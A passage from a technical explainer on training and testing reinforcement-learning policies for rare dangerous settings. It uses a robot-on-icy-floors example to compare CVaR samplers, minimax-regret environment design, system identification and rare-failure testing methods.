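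The ant task is the best test of a rare danger, because the cheetah's rare event is a reward. Simple oversampling was enough for the ant, since fixing the probability of damage at any of five values from 30 to 70 percent eventually matched FPO, though learning was slower at first. Oversampling probably did not distort the policy, because staying below speed 2 is better whether the risk of damage is 5 or 50 percent. On the floor, where more ice changes which policy is best, it would select the medium policy instead of the fast one.

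FPO needs control of the simulator for step 2 and the real probabilities for step 3. The Gaussian process also assumes that similar fingerprints and sampling rates lead to similar improvements. Measuring the average is easy with a short list of settings but impractical when many continuous parameters vary at once.

### The cross-entropy method

When the objective is CVaR, the average over the worst fraction α of cases, only the tail matters. The cross-entropy method learns to sample from that tail by repeatedly fitting the sampling distribution to the worst recent episodes. Take the fast policy with α = 0.05, and suppose small differences in return break ties between episodes on the same kind of floor. In a typical run:

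1. The first batch of 100 has 1 icy, 9 damp and 90 dry floors. The worst 20 episodes include the icy floor, all the damp ones and 10 dry ones. The next batch therefore draws ice 5 percent of the time, damp 45 percent and dry 50 percent.
2. The second batch has 5 icy, 45 damp and 50 dry floors. The algorithm keeps the episodes that would fall in the worst 5 percent on real floors, which are the 5 icy ones and the worst 20 damp ones. Their weights are all 0.2, so the next batch draws ice 20 percent of the time and damp 80 percent.

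These are exactly the proportions in the worst 5 percent of real days. The first step uses the worst 20 percent because a distribution fitted to five episodes would be unreliable.

Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues built this into an algorithm called CeSoR in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). The tail changes as the policy learns, so CeSoR draws 20 percent of each batch from the original distribution to detect new dangers. They proved that sampling directly from the tail would reduce the variance of the CVaR gradient by at least a factor of 1/α, or 20 at α = 0.05. The actual gain is smaller, because the fitted distribution only approximates the tail.

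CeSoR also limits each weight to between 1/5 and 5 for numerical stability, which can change the objective. In the example with ice at 30 percent, the weight of an icy episode would rise from 1/30 to 1/5. The weighted average would then be 65.4 for fast and 82.5 for medium, so training for the average would select medium.

### When training ignores successful strategies

Sampling more bad settings does not by itself solve "blindness to success", where CVaR training discards the episodes that show a better strategy. Greenberg and colleagues give a bound on how likely ordinary CVaR training is to recover. If a fraction β of episodes all have the same lowest return, and β is larger than α, the probability that training escapes within n updates is at most

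n · exp(−2N(β − α)²)

where N is the number of episodes per update. With N = 400, α = 0.05 and β = 0.25, the chance of escaping within a million updates is below one in ten million. Increasing the batch size only makes escape less likely.

They demonstrated this in the maze that Mead and colleagues later used, which has a guarded short route. The guard is present in 20 percent of episodes and deducts 32 points on average. During standard CVaR training, the agent took the long, safe route in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but none of these episodes was in the worst 5 percent. In most updates, every episode in the worst 5 percent had timed out with a score of −32, so the gradient was zero.

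CeSoR therefore starts with α = 1, which uses every episode, and lowers it steadily to the chosen value over the first 80 percent of training. The agent learned the risky short route when trained with this schedule alone, and still overlooked the long route when trained with the cross-entropy sampler alone. It learned to take the long route only when the two were combined.

According to the CeSoR paper, the sampler maintains risk aversion while α is still high. Exact importance weights would cancel that effect at α = 1, because the weighted objective would equal the ordinary average, which favours the short route. The limits on the weights may therefore be part of why CeSoR works.

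In a driving task, a car followed an erratic leader that braked hard in 0.2 percent of its decisions. CeSoR reduced the average cost in the worst 1 percent of episodes by 28 percent compared with ordinary training and standard CVaR training. The car trained with CeSoR kept a greater distance and avoided the rare accidents that occurred with ordinary training. In a third task, assigning servers to user requests, CeSoR's policy used five servers by default and added more when demand rose, whereas the policy from standard CVaR training always used eight.

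The algorithm needs known probabilities and a simulator that lets the designer change them. The family of sampling distributions must be able to concentrate on the dangerous settings, but returns do not have to vary smoothly with the parameters.

### RoML drops the weights deliberately

*Train Hard, Fight Easy* (Greenberg, Chechik and colleagues, 2023) extended the sampler to meta-learning, which trains a policy to adapt to each new task from its recent experience. A task can be a particular body mass or level of damping, so it corresponds to a setting. The paper's algorithm, RoML, uses importance weights to find the tail and update the sampler, but not to update the policy.

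Averaging without weights is correct if the sampler draws settings in the same proportions as the tail. In the floor example, the sampler ended up drawing 20 percent ice and 80 percent damp. The unweighted average for fast on those floors is 0.2 × (−500) + 0.8 × 60 = −52, which is its CVaR at 5 percent. If the sampler draws too much or too little ice, the policy trains for a different objective.

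RoML also defines the tail by each task's expected return instead of by single episodes. Greenberg and colleagues prove that this removes the restriction on baselines in the CVaR gradient, because the policy affects how likely a bad episode is but not how likely a heavy body is. Standard algorithms with a learned critic therefore do not bias the gradient. The proof assumes that the tail tasks are known, but in the experiments RoML estimated each task's return from a single run of two episodes.

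Adding RoML to two existing meta-learning methods improved the average return on the worst 5 percent of tasks in all 18 tested combinations of method and simulated robot task. On a cheetah with varying mass, that return rose from 1,072 to 1,259, but some gains were negligible, such as 1,140 to 1,141. The average over all tasks improved in five of the 18 combinations. A simpler version that discarded all but the worst 5 percent of tasks failed to learn any of the cheetah tasks, which supports oversampling hard tasks instead of discarding the rest.

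Like CeSoR, RoML needs known probabilities and control of the simulator. Its sampling distributions also work well only when the dangerous settings are close together. A distribution with one peak works if only low friction is dangerous. If ice and rubber are both dangerous but concrete, whose friction lies between theirs, is safe, the distribution either favours one dangerous surface over the other or spends many episodes on concrete.

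### Active domain randomization

The methods above all use the real probabilities somewhere. Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, instead require only a range for each parameter and a reference setting, which is generally easier, as *Generating Automatic Curricula via Self-Supervised Active Domain Randomization* (2020) notes. Their method works as follows:

1. Several sampling networks propose settings within the allowed ranges.
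2. The current policy runs in each proposed setting and in the reference setting.
3. Another network, the discriminator, learns to tell the two groups of episodes apart.
4. The sampling networks earn a reward for settings that the discriminator recognizes as different. An extra term keeps their proposals diverse.
5. The policy trains on the proposed settings, without importance weights.

Active domain randomization treats a difference in behaviour as a sign of a weakness in the policy. In a lunar landing task, engine strength varied from 8 to 20, and weaker engines made landing harder. Uniform sampling produced a policy that failed with weak engines. Active domain randomization performed almost as well as sampling from a range of 8 to 11 that the researchers had picked by hand. It sampled almost uniformly for the first 650,000 steps, then concentrated on strong engines until the policy could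 handle them, and finally moved to weak ones.

It also did better than uniform sampling in a reaching task with eight varying parameters, and in all but one test region of a task where a robot arm pushed a puck. These results concern difficult settings more than rare ones. Engine strengths from 8 to 11 make up a quarter of the lander's range, so uniform sampling already provided plenty of examples.

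A setting can change a robot's behaviour without being dangerous. A robot that correctly slows down on ice behaves differently there, so the method could keep sampling ice after the robot has learned to handle it. The method could also keep sampling impossible settings, because the robot's failures there are easy to recognize. The lander's range avoided this problem by excluding engine strengths below 7.5, which make landing impossible. Feasibility-Guided Exploration, by So and colleagues, instead distinguishes settings that some policy has survived from those that no policy has.

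Active domain randomization requires control of the simulator but not the probabilities of different parameter settings. It moves through the parameter ranges in continuous steps, so it works best if nearby settings cause similar behaviour. Without probabilities, though, users can't tell which average return the policy maximizes, and the method may sample settings at rates unlike those in any real environment.

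### Dangers that no sample has reached

All these samplers learn from simulated episodes, so they cannot directly increase the sampling of a danger that has not yet appeared in any episode. Until the danger appears, the estimates may also look reliable. In the comparison of fast and medium, fast leads by 11.8 points in a typical batch of 100 floors without ice, with an estimated standard error of only 1.0, although its true lead is 6.9 points.

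The cross-entropy method can make the problem worse. If the first batch contains no ice and the sampler treats the three floors as separate categories, the fitted probability of ice is zero. Later batches contain ice only if the algorithm also draws from the original distribution. CeSoR does this for a fifth of its episodes, but most of the RoML experiments did not.

A sampler that treats friction as a continuous number can do better. Fast loses 40 points on damp floors, so its worst episodes shift the sampling distribution toward lower friction, which makes ice more likely to be sampled before the robot has encountered it. This works because the danger increases gradually. A robot arm might vibrate violently at one particular load mass but perform normally at slightly different masses, in which case no bad episodes would shift sampling toward the dangerous mass.

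CeSoR's main protection against a danger that comes without warning is the episodes it samples from the original distribution. Its maze experiment used 80 such episodes in each of 250 updates, or 20,000 in total. That many episodes would include a one-in-a-thousand setting about 20 times, but would have only a 2 percent chance of including a one-in-a-million setting at all.

ALOQ can miss a narrow range of dangerous settings for a different reason. Safe results on either side of the range can lead the Gaussian process to predict, with high confidence, that everything between them is safe. FPO avoids this when there are few enough settings for it to evaluate the policy in every one. That would be practical for the 81 combinations of damaged legs, but not for friction and mass, which vary continuously.

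## Regret objectives and policies that identify the setting

A policy's regret in a given setting is the best attainable return minus the policy's own return. A robot incurs regret if it drives slowly on a dry floor, which wastes time, or drives fast on ice and crashes. A designer can train for low regret directly by choosing the policy whose largest regret across settings is lowest. Alternatively, the robot can try to reduce its regret by identifying the floor as it drives and adjusting its speed.

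### Regret on the four floors

With the no-traction floor included, the best returns in the floor example are 100 on dry floors, 80 on damp ones, 30 on ice and −600 with no traction. Subtracting each policy's return from these gives its regret:

| Policy | Dry | Damp | Icy | No traction | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fast | 0 | 20 | 530 | 0 | 530 |
| Medium | 15 | 0 | 50 | 10 | 50 |
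| Slow | 60 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 60 |

Minimax regret selects the medium policy. On the same four floors, minimax return selected the fast policy because it lost the least on the floor with no traction. Regret on that floor is at most 20 because all policies do similarly badly there, so the floor has little influence on the choice. Like minimax return, minimax regret ignores how often each floor occurs.

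In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trace this rule to the decision theorist Leonard Savage. They match domain randomization with Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, which treats all possibilities as equally likely, and minimax return with a rule from Abraham Wald.

Two policies can have the same largest regret even when one does more harm. Suppose slow scored 50 on dry floors instead of 40. Its largest regret would then be 50, the same as medium's, and the objective would treat the two policies as equally good. But slow's regret comes from a late delivery on a dry floor, while medium's comes from a loss on ice. If that loss involves hitting someone, few designers would be indifferent between the policies. They would have to include the harm in the return. For example, lowering medium's score on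 ice from −20 to −40 raises its regret to 70, and the objective then selects slow.

The minimax regret choice can also depend on policies that nobody would use. For example, a crawling policy might score 45 on ice, 5 on dry and damp floors, and −620 with no traction. Its largest regret is 95, the second-worst of the four policies. But adding it raises the best attainable return on ice to 45, which raises medium's regret there to 65. Slow, whose largest regret is 60, then becomes the minimax regret choice, although the returns of slow and medium have not changed.

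### Estimating the best return with a second policy

Regret is hard to compute because the designer needs the best attainable return in every setting, which could take a separate training run for each one. Dennis and colleagues avoid this with PAIRED, which trains two policies side by side. The *protagonist* is the policy that the designer wants, and the *antagonist* supplies an estimate of what is attainable. A third network, the adversary, proposes settings. Each round of training has four steps:

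1. The adversary proposes a setting.
2. Both policies run several episodes in it.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. It updates the adversary and the antagonist to raise this estimate, and the protagonist to lower it.

If the adversary proposes a floor with no traction, both policies fail and the regret estimate is close to zero, so the adversary gains little by proposing it again. Rewards usually favour finishing quickly, so the antagonist earns a higher return in easier settings. The adversary therefore does best with the easiest setting that the protagonist still fails, and must find harder ones as the protagonist improves.

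Dennis and colleagues prove that the protagonist follows a minimax regret policy if training reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and antagonist could not raise the regret even by changing their strategies together. Training may never reach such an equilibrium. The estimated regret can also be zero in a dangerous setting. If the protagonist and antagonist both crash on ice and score −500, for example, the estimate is zero, but the true regret is 530.

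A second theorem concerns tasks in which every outcome is clearly a success or a failure. If some policy succeeds wherever success is possible, minimax regret selects a policy that does so too. The theorem requires the returns for successes to differ from one another by less than the gap between the worst success and the best failure, and likewise for failures. The floor example doesn't meet that condition. If negative returns count as failures, the worst success scores 30 and the best failure −20, a gap of 50, but successes range from 30 to 100, a spread of 70. The slow policy succeeds on every floor where success is possible, yet minimax regret selects the medium policy, which fails on ice. If every success returned 1 and every failure 0, minimax regret would select the slow policy.

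Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with minimax training on a simulated hopper, using adversaries that applied torques to its joints. They raised the torque limit gradually over 300 rounds, then removed it. The minimax adversary drove the hopper's reward to zero for the rest of training, while the PAIRED adversary kept the task solvable. When the researchers then changed the hopper's mass and friction, the PAIRED policy performed better. They had deliberately left the minimax adversary unrestricted, whereas Pinto and colleagues had limited their adversary's force to keep it from making the task impossible. The result therefore shows that a regret objective can remove the need to tune the limit, but it does not show that PAIRED outperforms minimax training with a well-tuned limit.

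### Estimates that follow success instead of regret

Later methods in this field, known as unsupervised environment design, mostly estimate regret without an antagonist. One common score, MaxMC, is the highest return the policy has achieved so far in a setting minus the return the critic predicts. Another, positive value loss, averages how far outcomes exceed the critic's predictions.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked these scores on 2,500 layouts of a simulated robot navigation task, spread evenly from layouts the robot never solved to ones it always solved. MaxMC correlated slightly with the success rate and not at all with how much the robot could learn. Positive value loss did a little better but often gave high scores to layouts the robot had already mastered. The researchers suspect the problem lies in the critic, which has to predict returns from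 a very limited view of the surroundings. Training on true regret worked well where they could compute it, so they attribute the poor results to the estimates rather than the objective.

Their replacement scores each setting by p(1 − p) instead of regret, where p is the policy's success rate. The score is highest for settings that the policy solves half the time. This method beat the existing ones in four simulated domains. But if a policy crashes on ice every time, p = 0 and ice scores zero, the same as a floor the policy has mastered.

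*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) returned to estimating regret. Its measure, maximised negative advantage (MNA), is based on the point in an episode where the reward so far plus the critic's prediction of the remaining return is highest. Suppose the critic predicts a return of 50 when a robot starts a crossing. Halfway over, this total reaches 90, and then the robot crashes. If the dynamics are deterministic and the predictions exact, a policy that repeated the first half could expect 90, so the best attainable return is at least 90 and the regret is at least 40. MNA averages a refined version of this estimate over the episode.

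An overly optimistic critic can make an impossible setting appear to have high regret. Mead and colleagues therefore give a score of zero to any setting that the policy has never solved. Under that rule, ice scores zero, just like the no-traction floor, until the policy first crosses it safely. Feasibility-Guided Exploration, the method of So and colleagues, instead favours unsolved settings in training, because a failure may only mean that the policy was poor. For a robot that might encounter ice, this seems the better use of simulation, as long as the set doesn't contain too many impossible settings.

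Mead and colleagues found that MNA consistently outperformed the earlier scores in their experiments. They paired it with a generator that builds each environment while the policy explores it. This suits a maze but not a friction coefficient, which applies from the first step.

Most guarantees in this field hold only if training converges. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) changed the objective so that they could prove convergence when the policy and the adversary have exactly opposed goals. Their method beat earlier ones in two of three environments.

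### Regret that no policy can remove

The medium-speed policy has a regret of 50 on ice because the robot doesn't know which floor it is on. Choosing its speed at random can reduce this regret. If the robot goes at medium speed on 63 percent of crossings and slowly on the rest, its expected regret is 31.6 on both dry and icy floors and lower on the other two. No mixture of the three policies has a lower worst-case expected regret. The adversary's best reply is to choose dry floors about 53 percent of the time and icy floors about 47 percent.

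Suppose the building also has carpets, which the robot can recognize by camera but has not yet learned to cross well. Its regret there is 25, and practice would reduce it to zero. The adversary never selects carpet, because 25 is less than 31.6. The robot therefore keeps practising on dry and icy floors, where it has nothing left to learn, and does not improve on carpet.

Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, call this regret stagnation. Their algorithm, ReMiDi, first trains against an ordinary regret adversary for a fixed time. It then starts a new adversary that may choose only settings the robot can tell apart from the earlier ones, and leaves the policy unchanged in any situation that could also have arisen in the earlier settings. In the example, the robot then trains on carpet while its behaviour on dry and icy floors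 stays the same. ReMiDi repeats this with further adversaries.

The experiments tested the idea on four simulated robots. In some episodes the robot had to walk while a disturbance rescaled its motor commands. In others it had to guess an arbitrary action and received a large reward or penalty for its guess. The table shows the average returns after training for walking without disturbances.

| Robot | Regret adversary | Minimax return adversary | ReMiDi |
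| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

The first two adversaries mostly chose the guessing game, so those robots hardly practised walking. Beukman and colleagues designed the tasks to cause stagnation, and they acknowledge that it has not been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. One reason they give is that inaccurate regret estimates partly mask it. ReMiDi also requires checking whether a sequence of observations could have come from an earlier setting, which is easy in these tasks but difficult with noisy sensors and continuous friction values.

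### Inferring friction and mass from recent motion

A robot that could tell all the floors apart would have no regret. On the three ordinary floors it would average 0.90 × 100 + 0.09 × 80 + 0.01 × 30 = 97.5, compared with 90.4 for fast and 83.5 for medium.

The robot can get much of the information it needs from its own motion. With a heavier load, the same motor command produces less acceleration, and a wheel that turns faster than the robot moves is slipping. Estimating parameters from such data is called system identification. A common approach is to train a network to predict the parameters from recent states and actions, and to give the prediction to the policy as an input. The network is trained in simulation, where the true values are known. Xie, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets*, note that such methods had already transferred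 from simulation to the real world, citing Rapid Motor Adaptation, a 2021 method for legged robots, among other work.

Some parameters don't show up in time. Xie and colleagues give the example of a robot arm that must insert a peg into one of two boxes. The nearer box accepts only small pegs, and the arm has time to try only one box. It can tell how strongly it responds to commands after a few movements, but it can't learn the size of the peg before choosing. For settings that the robot cannot tell apart, Xie and colleagues describe the goal as minimizing the worst gap to the best policy for the true setting, which is minimax regret. Their algorithm, SIRSA, trains for CVaR instead:

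1. Start with an uncertainty set, described by a centre and a width for each parameter.
2. At each time step, four networks predict the parameters from the current set and recent motion. The average of their predictions becomes the new centre, and their disagreement the new width.
3. The policy chooses an action from the state and the current set.
4. During training, a critic estimates the return for 50 settings drawn from the set, and the algorithm improves the policy on the worst fraction α of them.

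A robust policy is normally trained for one uncertainty set and must be retrained for a new one. SIRSA's policy takes the set as an input, so one network can act more conservatively when the set is wide than when it is narrow. For the more complex robots, Xie and colleagues trained the policy on 80 sets, with ten settings from each.

They first compared identification and robust training separately, on a simulated point that had to steer closely around an obstacle. When only the speed was uncertain, one time step was enough to reveal it, and identification had the better worst-case return, while the robust policy was needlessly cautious. When only the obstacle's size was uncertain, the robust policy did better, because the point could measure the obstacle only by touching it, which incurred a penalty.

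The next table covers two harder tasks, the peg task and a half-cheetah task in which mass, joint friction and joint failure rates are uncertain. "Worst" is the lowest return among 50 settings drawn from each of 20 new uncertainty sets, averaged over the sets.

| Method | Half-cheetah, worst | Half-cheetah, average | Peg, worst | Peg, average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SIRSA | 4,146 | 4,872 | 83.4 | 109.5 |
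| Identification, trained for the average | 3,774 | 4,393 | 73.7 | 101.3 |
| EPOpt, given the uncertainty set | 3,806 | 4,477 | 70.6 | 96.9 |
| EPOpt | 2,272 | 2,717 | 43.2 | 75.1 |
| Policy given the true setting | 4,246 | 4,851 | 78.2 | 122.0 |

Telling the policy which uncertainty set applies made the largest difference, as the two EPOpt rows show. The evidence for adding risk aversion to identification is much weaker. Xie and colleagues tried four values of α and reported the best one for each method. On the half-cheetah, SIRSA's best was α = 1, which is the plain average, so risk aversion can't explain its lead of 372 over ordinary identification. That lead is also only slightly larger than the combined standard error of about 340. On the peg task, where the size stays unknown until it matters, SIRSA's worst-case return was 83.4 with α = 0.5 and 73.5 with α = 1. This difference fits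 the theory but is only about one and a half standard errors.

SIRSA keeps updating its estimate of the setting, unlike the earlier two-action policy, which estimated it only once. When the half-cheetah's parameters changed every 50 time steps, SIRSA scored 4,913, compared with 4,336 for EPOpt given the uncertainty set. Its performance also fell more slowly than that of the robust methods when the true setting lay outside the initial set. All these tests were in simulation, and nearly every uncertain parameter was either obvious within a step or impossible to learn. How SIRSA performs when the robot needs a planned series of actions to identify the setting remains an open question.

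### Updating the probabilities of settings

SIRSA represents uncertainty as a range, whereas Bayes' rule updates a probability for each setting. The rule multiplies each setting's probability by the chance of the observed motion in that setting, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose the robot drives its first metre too slowly to crash, and a wheel slips on that metre with probability 0.05 on dry floors, 0.3 on damp floors and 0.9 on ice.

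| | Dry | Damp | Icy | Highest average return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the test | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.010 | Fast, 90.4 |
| After a slip | 0.556 | 0.333 | 0.111 | Medium, 71.7 |
| After no slip | 0.930 | 0.069 | 0.001 | Fast, 96.6 |

A robot that goes at medium speed after a slip and fast otherwise averages 94.6, so the test is worthwhile if the slow metre lowers the score by less than about 4.2 points. The robot still crashes on one icy floor in ten, because the wheel doesn't slip during the test and the robot then drives fast.

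Rajeswaran and colleagues used the same rule in 2016 to correct EPOpt's training distribution. After each episode on the target machine, they updated the probabilities of different torso masses and friction values, then retrained the hopper in simulation on the new distribution. The true values were very unlikely under the initial distribution. After five episodes, the hopper could complete an episode without falling, and after 11 it had a good policy. Training from scratch on the target would have taken more than 20,000 episodes.

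The target machine in this experiment was another simulation, so a few early falls did no harm. The update can also work poorly when the true value is one the designer considered unlikely. It uses a random sample of settings, and a sample drawn from the designer's own distribution may include none near that value. Rajeswaran and colleagues sampled the whole range evenly and corrected with importance weights, which takes more computation as the number of parameters grows.

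### Planning a test, and planning it cautiously

A Bayes-adaptive MDP includes the current probabilities in the state, so the robot can plan actions for the information they might provide. In the example, it would drive the first metre slowly because it might learn something from the wheel. Rajeswaran and colleagues pointed out that exact planning is hard in continuous robot control.

Risk-averse planning replaces the average return with CVaR, which can change whether a test helps. With no penalty for the slow metre, the plan above has a CVaR of 89.2 over the worst half of crossings, compared with 82 for always going at medium speed. Over the worst tenth, the plan's CVaR is 52.6, compared with 70 for medium speed. The plan does worse there because the wheel usually doesn't slip during the test on damp floors, so the robot then drives fast and scores 60 instead of 80. A planner that maximizes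 CVaR over the worst tenth would therefore ignore the test and go at medium speed.

The planner also has to apply CVaR to the whole crossing from the start. If it instead recalculates after the test, using the worst tenth of the outcomes still possible, it selects slow after a slip, because icy floors make up that entire tenth, and medium after no slip. Each choice is best at that moment, but together they give a CVaR of only 45.7 over all crossings, because the robot moves slowly across many dry floors where a wheel happened to slip. SIRSA applies CVaR afresh to its current uncertainty set, so it could have the same problem. Xie and colleagues mention a different safeguard in RAMCP (Sharma et al., 2019), a planner that allows for errors in the initial probabilities.

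### When the evidence comes too late or misleads

Driving the first metre slowly works only because the example assumes that a wheel can slip harmlessly. If the robot can measure the floor's grip only at speed, it crashes the first time it slips. It then correctly identifies the ice, but only after losing 500 points, so its average stays at 90.4, no better than that of a robot that learns nothing. Identification can't replace caution in that case, just as the point couldn't safely measure the obstacle by hitting it.

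Data from dry floors can cause a subtler failure. If the robot crosses three metres without a slip, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of ice from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 80,000. That estimate is correct for today's floor, but suppose the robot keeps it overnight and the next morning's floor is icy. When a wheel slips on the first metre, the robot raises the probability of ice to only about 1 in 5,300 and drives fast. If it had started again from 1 in 100, the same slip would have made it choose medium.

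EPOpt's update assumes that the target's parameters stay the same from one episode to the next. This is reasonable for a torso's mass but wrong for a floor that changes daily. Retraining makes the mistake harder to undo, because the simulator then produces almost no icy episodes, and the CVaR objective at α = 0.1 can raise their total weight to at most 1 in 8,000. The designer can avoid this by keeping the probabilities for changing parameters separate from those for lasting ones, and by restoring the original probability of ice before each crossing.

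## Testing a trained policy in rare settings

A policy trained with any of the remedies so far, from CVaR to identifying the floor, can still fail in some settings, so someone has to test it before using it. A published "worst case" may be the lowest average return on a grid of settings, a low percentile of returns, or a bound that holds with a stated confidence. Only the bound limits how often the policy could fail in untested conditions. But bounding the failure rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 trials without a failure.

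### Gaps in the grid

Suppose a robot arm carries loads of 5 to 20 kg and vibrates violently if the load is between 12 and 13 kg. A test at ten evenly spaced loads includes 11.7 kg and 13.3 kg but nothing in between, so the arm passes. If all loads are equally likely, one in 15 falls in the dangerous range. A test with ten randomly chosen loads would miss that range about half the time, and a test with 100 would miss it about once in 1,000 tests.

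With three uncertain parameters, a grid of 1,000 points contains only ten values of each. If the vibration depends only on mass, the test tries the same ten masses 100 times each and still misses the band. A dangerous band can cover almost a ninth of a parameter's range without touching a grid point. A thousand random settings would almost certainly hit a band that wide, but they would still have a 37 percent chance of missing a region that makes up 0.1 percent of the set.

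Grids become impractical with many parameters, so *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems* (2024) introduces IWOCS, an algorithm that searches for bad settings during training with CMA-ES, which samples candidate settings and moves toward the worst ones. A version of IWOCS that searched a grid instead averaged about twice M2TD3's normalized worst-case score. But if training and testing use the same grid, both would miss any failure at settings between its points. Testing on fresh random settings avoids this problem.

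A low percentile, such as the one used for EPOpt's hopper, doesn't reflect how low the returns below it are.

### Crashes hidden by averaging

Tests on a grid usually run several episodes at each point and average the returns. If a robot scores 100 in 29 crossings and −500 in the thirtieth, its average is 80, which could also come from a slightly slow robot that never crashes. If the robot crashes in 2 percent of crossings on some floor, the test may also record no crashes there. The chance of this is 55 percent with 30 episodes and 90 percent with five.

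Researchers often average again over training runs, which can hide a bad one. If nine trained policies have a worst-case return of 900 and the tenth has 0, the published figure is 810, but an engineer who trains only one policy might get the tenth. Derman and colleagues went further when they scored SR-AC on the pendulum, counting only the best 200 of 800 episodes.

Noise can also make the worst case look too bad. Suppose a policy's expected return is 100 in each of 1,000 settings, and single-episode returns have a standard deviation of 30. The lowest of the 1,000 averages will be around 82 with 30 episodes per setting and around 57 with five. The number of episodes alone can change a published worst case by 25 points. Running the worst-looking setting again with new episodes removes this bias.

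### Why a clean record of n trials supports a bound of 3/n

Suppose a policy fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability that n trials contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is the usual 95 percent upper bound, because if the true failure rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials would be less than 5 percent. For a bound of 1 in 100,000, n is 3/0.00001, or about 300,000.

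The test is hard to pass. Even a policy that fails once in 200,000 trials, half the allowed rate, has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 300,000 trials without a failure. One failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a test that allows for one has to be planned from the start with about 474,000 trials. If the engineer retrains the policy after a failure, the count restarts from zero, because the earlier trials tested a different policy.

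The trials must also come from the conditions in which the robot will work. A robot that crosses each of 100 floors 3,000 times has completed 300,000 crossings but been tested on only 100 floors. If it never crashes, then by the rule it could still crash on up to 3 percent of floors. If the crossings take place in a simulator, the bound applies only to the simulator's floors.

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar et al., 2018) gives the example of a carmaker for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. The car is worth deploying only if it causes fewer than one accident per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, showing this takes 300 million miles without an accident.

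### Learning where a policy is likely to fail

Uesato and colleagues reduced the number of trials with a network that predicts failures. A well-trained policy fails too rarely to provide examples for such a network, so they used failures from earlier in the same policy's training, when it was worse. The method works as follows:

1. During training, record the starting conditions of each episode, how far training had progressed, and whether the policy failed.
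2. Train a network on these records to predict the probability of failure.
3. Draw many possible starting conditions and use the network to score them, which costs little because it needs no simulation.
4. Run the finished policy from the start with the highest score. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with new draws until the policy fails.

They tested this on a simulated car that had to avoid the walls of randomly generated tracks, and on a humanoid that had to stay upright. They trained five policies for each task. The table shows the median number of episodes before the first failure, and the number needed to estimate the failure rate to within a factor of three with 95 percent reliability.

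| Task | First failure, random testing | First failure, with predictor | Failure rate, random testing | Failure rate, with predictor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driving | 1,000 | 5 | 11,000 | 750 |
| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 510,000 | 15,000 |

Training the humanoid took fewer than 300,000 episodes. By the 3/n rule, a tester would need about 330,000 random episodes for a 95 percent chance of seeing it fall at least once, so random testing would take more episodes than training. Random testing took 77 hours on average to find a fall. Testing with the predictor took about six minutes, after 70 minutes of training the network.

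A search that deliberately visits bad starts can find a failure quickly, but it doesn't measure how often the policy fails. To estimate that rate, Uesato and colleagues draw starts from the real distribution, keep each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted failure probability, and correct for this selection with importance weights. A start predicted to fail once in 100 attempts is ten times as likely to be kept as one predicted to fail once in 10,000.

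The savings are smaller for estimating failure rates (15-fold and 34-fold) than for finding a first failure, because the sample has to cover every type of failure. But a failure rate helps a designer choose between policies. Of 50 humanoid policies from different stages of training, 36 never fell when tested at random, so random testing could not rank those 36. With the predictor, Uesato and colleagues picked a policy more than three times as reliable as the one they picked using random testing.

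The method depends on earlier versions of the policy failing in ways similar to the final version. A robot that learns to drive fast only near the end of training may crash on ice even though its slower versions never did. The predictor would then give icy floors a low score, the search would rarely test them, and the estimated failure rate would usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues suggest also running random tests and using their result if several failures occur. This at most doubles the amount of testing.

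The experiments varied starting positions and track shapes, not friction or mass. The paper treats simulator parameters as something else the tester can control, so a designer could also give them to the predictor. However, the savings in the table don't show how well that would work.

### Rare events in simulated traffic

Predictions from earlier failures matter less if the test can measure how close each run came to failing. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) measured this by the shortest time to collision during a run. The simulator placed an automated car among five others on a two-kilometre stretch of highway. Networks trained on recordings of real traffic drove the other cars.

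They then applied the cross-entropy method, which CeSoR uses for training, to find starting positions, speeds and driving styles that produce dangerous runs. The method learned to surround the automated car with other cars and to make those behind it about 20 percent faster. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary sampling, depending on the threshold for danger. Importance weights then converted the frequency of dangerous events in these runs to their rate in normal traffic.

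For the rarest event, a time to collision below 0.14 seconds, O'Kelly and colleagues report these rates for a car that steers mainly by laser scanner:

| Sampling | Simulations in the estimate | Events per million runs | Standard error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 1,300,000 | 12.4 | 3.1 |
| Ordinary | 100,000 | 20 | 14.1 |
| Cross-entropy | 100,000 | 19.8 | 8.9 |

The cross-entropy method was more precise than ordinary sampling with the same number of simulations, but it had already used another 500,000 to learn where to sample. If ordinary sampling had used all 600,000, its standard error would have been about 4.6, roughly half that of the cross-entropy method. For a second car, which steered by camera, learning took only 20,000 simulations, and the cross-entropy method was more precise even with those counted. It used 50,000 further runs to estimate a rate of 59 per million,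 with a standard error of 18. Ordinary sampling would have had a standard error of about 39 with the same total number of runs.

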